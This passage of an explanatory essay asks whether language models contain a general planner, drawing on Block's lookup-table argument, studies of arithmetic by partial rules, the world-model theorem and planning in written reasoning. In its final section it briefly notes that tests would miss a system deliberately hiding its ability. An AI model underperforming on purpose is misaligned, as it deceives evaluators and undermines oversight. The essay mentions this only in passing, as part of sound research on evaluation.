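Two separate planners could both respond to the swap if they took their goal from a shared workspace. Similarly, swapping France for China changes the answers to questions about capitals and languages, but it doesn't show that one process answers both.

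If disabling the component did not affect timetable planning, the result would be harder to interpret. The network might have a second copy of the component that takes over, or the researchers might have disabled a part of the planner that is used only for routes. Disabling several candidate components together would help to distinguish these possibilities from separate planners.

Even a clear success would cover only two domains, and planning a route and planning a timetable both involve finding the lowest total. A shared routine for comparing totals could pass the test without being able to plan anything else. The researchers should add a domain with a different kind of goal, such as a puzzle where the player must avoid irreversible moves, and predict the component's effect there too.

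## Can a system act like a general planner without containing one?

Outsiders can give a commercial model more tasks but can rarely disable parts of it, so it would help them if success at enough different goals could prove that a system contains a general planner.

### A machine that looks up every reply

The philosopher Ned Block makes the classic argument that it can in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine built for an hour of typed conversation. Its programmers first list every conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and returns the next line. After the judge's second sentence, it searches for conversations that begin with all three lines so far, and so on. The machine can answer anything sensibly, yet Block says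 it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking before the conversation began.

In principle, a table could list every situation and goal, along with the next action a real planner would choose. Given a new goal, it would return a new plan, one action at a time. It would pass every behavioural test of planning because it would already contain every action a planner would take. So no number of correct plans can strictly prove that a system was planning when it produced them.

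Block accepts that a system could be intelligent even if it worked very differently from a human mind, as Martians might. He claims only that some ways of producing sensible behaviour don't count as intelligent. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's lack of intelligence shows in its linguistic behaviour, not in its inner processes.

The obvious objection is that nobody could build the table. Block considers an estimate of 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences. An hour's conversation might contain 100 of them, which gives 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Planning tables also grow exponentially. In a town with 300 addresses, where any combination may be due a parcel, there are 2^300 (about 2 × 10^90) possible delivery rounds.

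Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He adds that anyone who rules out the machine because it searches an impossibly large list is already judging it by its inner workings.

The size limit is still useful for studying a real network, because a system that does well on goals drawn at random from a set far too large to store can't be looking up whole answers. But it may still not be planning. The one-line rule "drive to the nearest address that still has a parcel" covers all 2^300 delivery rounds without comparing routes. Its routes would often be longer than necessary, but a system with many such rules, each correcting some of the others' mistakes, might do much better.

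### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Researchers have found language models doing something like this with arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four openly available models that had to complete problems such as "226 − 68 =" without writing any steps. In Llama3-8B, 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance on each operation. The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to simple rules. For example, one neuron was active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and made those answers more likely.

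Several rules can together produce an answer that none of them gives alone. Suppose one rule favours answers from 150 to 180, another favours answers that end in 8, and a third favours answers from 155 to 165. Only 158 gets support from all three.

When the researchers disabled one type of rule, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on the problems where that rule applied. Disabling the neurons for several rules relevant to a problem lowered accuracy much more than disabling the same number of neurons for irrelevant rules. In Pythia-6.9B, which has saved versions from earlier in training, the rules built up gradually and already produced most of the accuracy in the earliest version that was good at arithmetic.

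These rules are much more compact than a table. There are about half a million additions in which no number exceeds 1,000, and the model handles them with a few thousand neurons. But the rules are narrower than column addition, which works for numbers of any length. It is also not obvious where they will fail. Nikankin and colleagues found that the problems Llama3-8B got wrong had more relevant rules, on average, than those it got right, but the rules gave the correct answer slightly less support. A planner made of partial rules might likewise make scattered errors on familiar problems, as a general planner with imperfect knowledge would.

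Later work found similar methods in a more capable model. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2025 study in which Claude added 36 and 59 partly by using the rough association "around 40 plus around 50 is around 92". It also cites work in which a network trained on the board game Othello kept track of the board using many local rules about particular squares instead of the general rules of the game.

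### The same picture from two different networks

Kumar and colleagues' experiment shows how much two networks can differ internally while producing the same output. They used small networks that take a point's position and return its colour, so running one for every point draws a picture. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked images they liked and the software bred variations of the networks behind them. The researchers then used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same arrangement of neurons, until its skull looked the same.

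The bred network uses the same components to produce both halves of the skull, and its activations are symmetrical from an early layer, while in the trained network symmetry appears only in the final picture. Changing one connection in the bred network could alter the height of the mouth or make the skull wink, but such changes in the trained network only distorted the picture.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it splits single ideas into separate pieces, and entangled, because things that should be independent affect each other. They suspect that large language models have the same problem. For example, GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in three out of three attempts, but got three chickens, two ducks and four geese wrong every time. GPT-4 gets both right. The researchers point out that GPT-4 may have acquired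 one general method of counting, or may just have enough separate methods to cover more cases. The same two explanations are possible when a model's planning improves everywhere.

The evidence about language models is thin. It comes mostly from a few prompts tried three times each, and the paired tasks are not always equally hard. For example, GPT-4o could replace chosen numbers in a list but not chosen words in a sentence, perhaps because changing a word can make the rest of the sentence ungrammatical. The skull network had to learn only one picture, so it gained nothing by representing symmetry. Kumar and colleagues leave open whether training on trillions of skulls would unify the representation or only produce more fragments.

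*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) states that two representations can be equivalent on everything researchers observe, yet disagree once someone intervenes. Further training is one way to intervene. Kumar and colleagues note that if a model uses separate machinery for arithmetic in calculus and in physics, a better method learned for calculus won't help with physics. The same should hold for planning. Researchers could teach a model one recognisable technique in delivery problems, such as scheduling the tightest bottleneck first, and see whether it starts using the technique in timetables. This test would be more specific than looking for a general rise in scores. Researchers would have to reward the technique without describing it, because a model could easily carry a phrase like "find the bottleneck" from one domain to another.

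### What a capable agent must know about its world

Success can't prove that an agent plans, but it can prove that the agent has learned a predictive model of its environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to meet a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned such a model, which approximates the probability that each action, taken in each situation, leads to each possible next situation.

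The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of situations, that the agent can see which one it is in, and that the probabilities never change. It also assumes that the agent has at least two actions, can get from any situation to any other, and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.

A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the depot, then cross the bridge", or a choice between such sequences. The longest sequence has n subgoals. For every goal up to that length, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

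In the proof, researchers recover the model by giving the agent carefully chosen goals and watching what it does. Suppose they want to find the probability P that a van gets through a mountain road. They ask the agent to try the road ten times and give it two ways to succeed. It can turn left first and then get through at most r times, or turn right first and then get through more than r times. Its first turn shows which outcome it treats as more likely.

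If P is 0.7, the chance of getting through more than six times in ten tries is 65%, so the agent should turn right when r is 6. The chance of getting through more than seven times is 38%, so it should turn left when r is 7. If an agent switches from right to left when r reaches 7, we can infer that P is roughly 0.7. Repeating this for every situation and action recovers the whole model.

The error in each recovered probability is at most:

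√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The table shows this limit when P is 0.7.

| Longest goal (n) | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Even an agent that performs only a tenth as well as possible must have a fairly accurate model if it performs that well on long enough goals. Rare events are an exception. If a road is blocked 1% of the time, an agent with n = 101 and δ = 0.1 could misestimate that probability by almost 1.5 percentage points, so it might not know that the road is ever blocked.

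The result doesn't hold for agents that only pursue goals one step away. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work, so its choices don't reveal the probabilities.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a random environment with 20 situations and five actions. All their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about competence. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to environments that the agent can't fully see and to agents that choose partly at random. For agents that randomise, the proof requires δ to be less than one-half.

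Real tasks often violate the remaining assumptions. One of these is that the agent can always get from any situation to any other, which rules out irreversible mistakes. An evacuation planner can make such a mistake if it sends a bus into deep water and can't get it back.

### One world model, many planners

Richens and colleagues state that the theorem shows the model exists in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem applies equally to a lookup table. If a table gave a good first action for each of the van's either-or goals, researchers could recover the road's probability from its entries, even though the table never predicts anything.

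A network with one internal model of the town might still plan separately in each domain. Separate routing and scheduling skills could both use travel times from that model, just as they could share a workspace like the one in Claude.

A shared world model does make integration easier. A planning procedure can use an accurate model to work out good actions for any well-defined goal without further practice, so a network that already has such a model lacks only the procedure. But the theorem gives no reason to think that training will add a planning procedure, or that it will add only one.

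### Planning in written reasoning

A model that reasons at length can also carry out the procedure in the text it writes, with the network computing one small step at a time, so the procedure might not be in any fixed circuit.

Column addition shows how this could work. A network with reliable rules only for sums of single digits can still add two 12-digit numbers by writing them down and working from right to left, one column at a time. If it gets each column right 99.9% of the time, it will get the whole sum right about 98.8% of the time. The written procedure is general even though the network's own rules are partial. Nikankin and colleagues' results are about answers given immediately, so they don't rule this out.

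In the evacuation, the model might write down the goal, list two orders for crossing the bridge, estimate that one takes five hours and the other three, and choose the faster one. The estimates could come from unrelated skills, but the model can compare them because both are in the text when it writes its choice.

There is a good case for calling this integration. A planner is a process, and the definition doesn't require it to run in any particular place. This one accepts any goal that can be stated in a sentence, and it combines separate skills by predicting and comparing results. Unlike a planning loop in a scaffold, it also comes from the model itself.

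However, the domains may share only a way of writing. Training could teach a model to write "option one, option two, so I choose" about everything, while separate routing and scheduling skills generate the routes and timetables it lists. If each skill produces only one good option, the comparison adds nothing. The model may also settle on an answer first and then write estimates that support it.

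Editing the text the model writes could help settle this. Researchers could pause the model after it has estimated five hours for one plan and three for the other, swap the two numbers, and let it continue. If its choices follow the edited numbers when it plans routes, timetables and purchases, the written comparison controls those choices. The estimates would have to rest on facts that the model can't easily recheck, or it might correct the edit. Researchers should also change the goal and see whether the model lists different options, because a planner needs options that suit the new goal.

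If both tests succeeded across many domains, we could fairly say that the model integrates its skills when it reasons in writing. The network might still lack a general planner when it answers immediately, and a search for one shared planning circuit could find nothing.

### Planners that tests miss

A system can therefore contain a planner that researchers fail to find. Block distinguishes a disposition to act intelligently from a capacity to do so. A system has the disposition if it would act intelligently in the given circumstances, but it can have the capacity without using it. His examples include a paralysed person and a machine programmed to believe that acting intelligently is against its interests. A planner is also a capacity, and it produces good plans only if the system has the right facts, enough room to work and some reason to use it.

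Tests can miss even a perfect planner if it lacks the knowledge a task requires. If a good plan depends on 20 facts and the system has an independent 90% chance of knowing each one, it will know all 20 only 12% of the time. Researchers can check for this by including the facts in the question. Richens and colleagues note a related weakness in the world-model method, which may underestimate what an agent knows if the agent plans badly, because it infers knowledge only from successful choices.

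A weak planner and a system with no planner both score zero on tests that are too hard. Smaller problems would help, but they are also easier to solve without planning. A van can make three stops in only six different orders, so a random guess is often right. With ten stops, there are more than 3.6 million orders. Testing a range of sizes is therefore better than testing just one. The most useful sizes are those at which guesses and simple rules have started to fail but a weak planner could still succeed.

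*An unused planner* is harder to rule out. A system may answer from habit because habit is usually good enough, or because its developers trained it to be brief. An awkward answer format can have a similar effect. In *lmgame-Bench*, the model did far better at online shopping once it no longer had to put its thoughts between special tags. Researchers should try several formats, allow plenty of room for reasoning and tell the system that the quality of its plan matters. But they shouldn't tell it to list its options, predict each result and pick the best, because those instructions would supply the planning method. These steps wouldn't reveal a planner in a system that was hiding its ability on purpose.

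These problems make a failed test weaker evidence than a passed one. Suppose researchers think a system has a 50% chance of containing a general planner. A system with a planner would pass their test only 30% of the time, because it often lacks the facts it needs, while a system without one would pass 5% of the time by using partial rules. A pass should raise their estimate to 86%, but a failure should lower it only to 42%. If supplying the facts raised the pass rate to 90% for a system with a planner and left it at 5% for a system without one, a failure would lower the estimate to about 10%.
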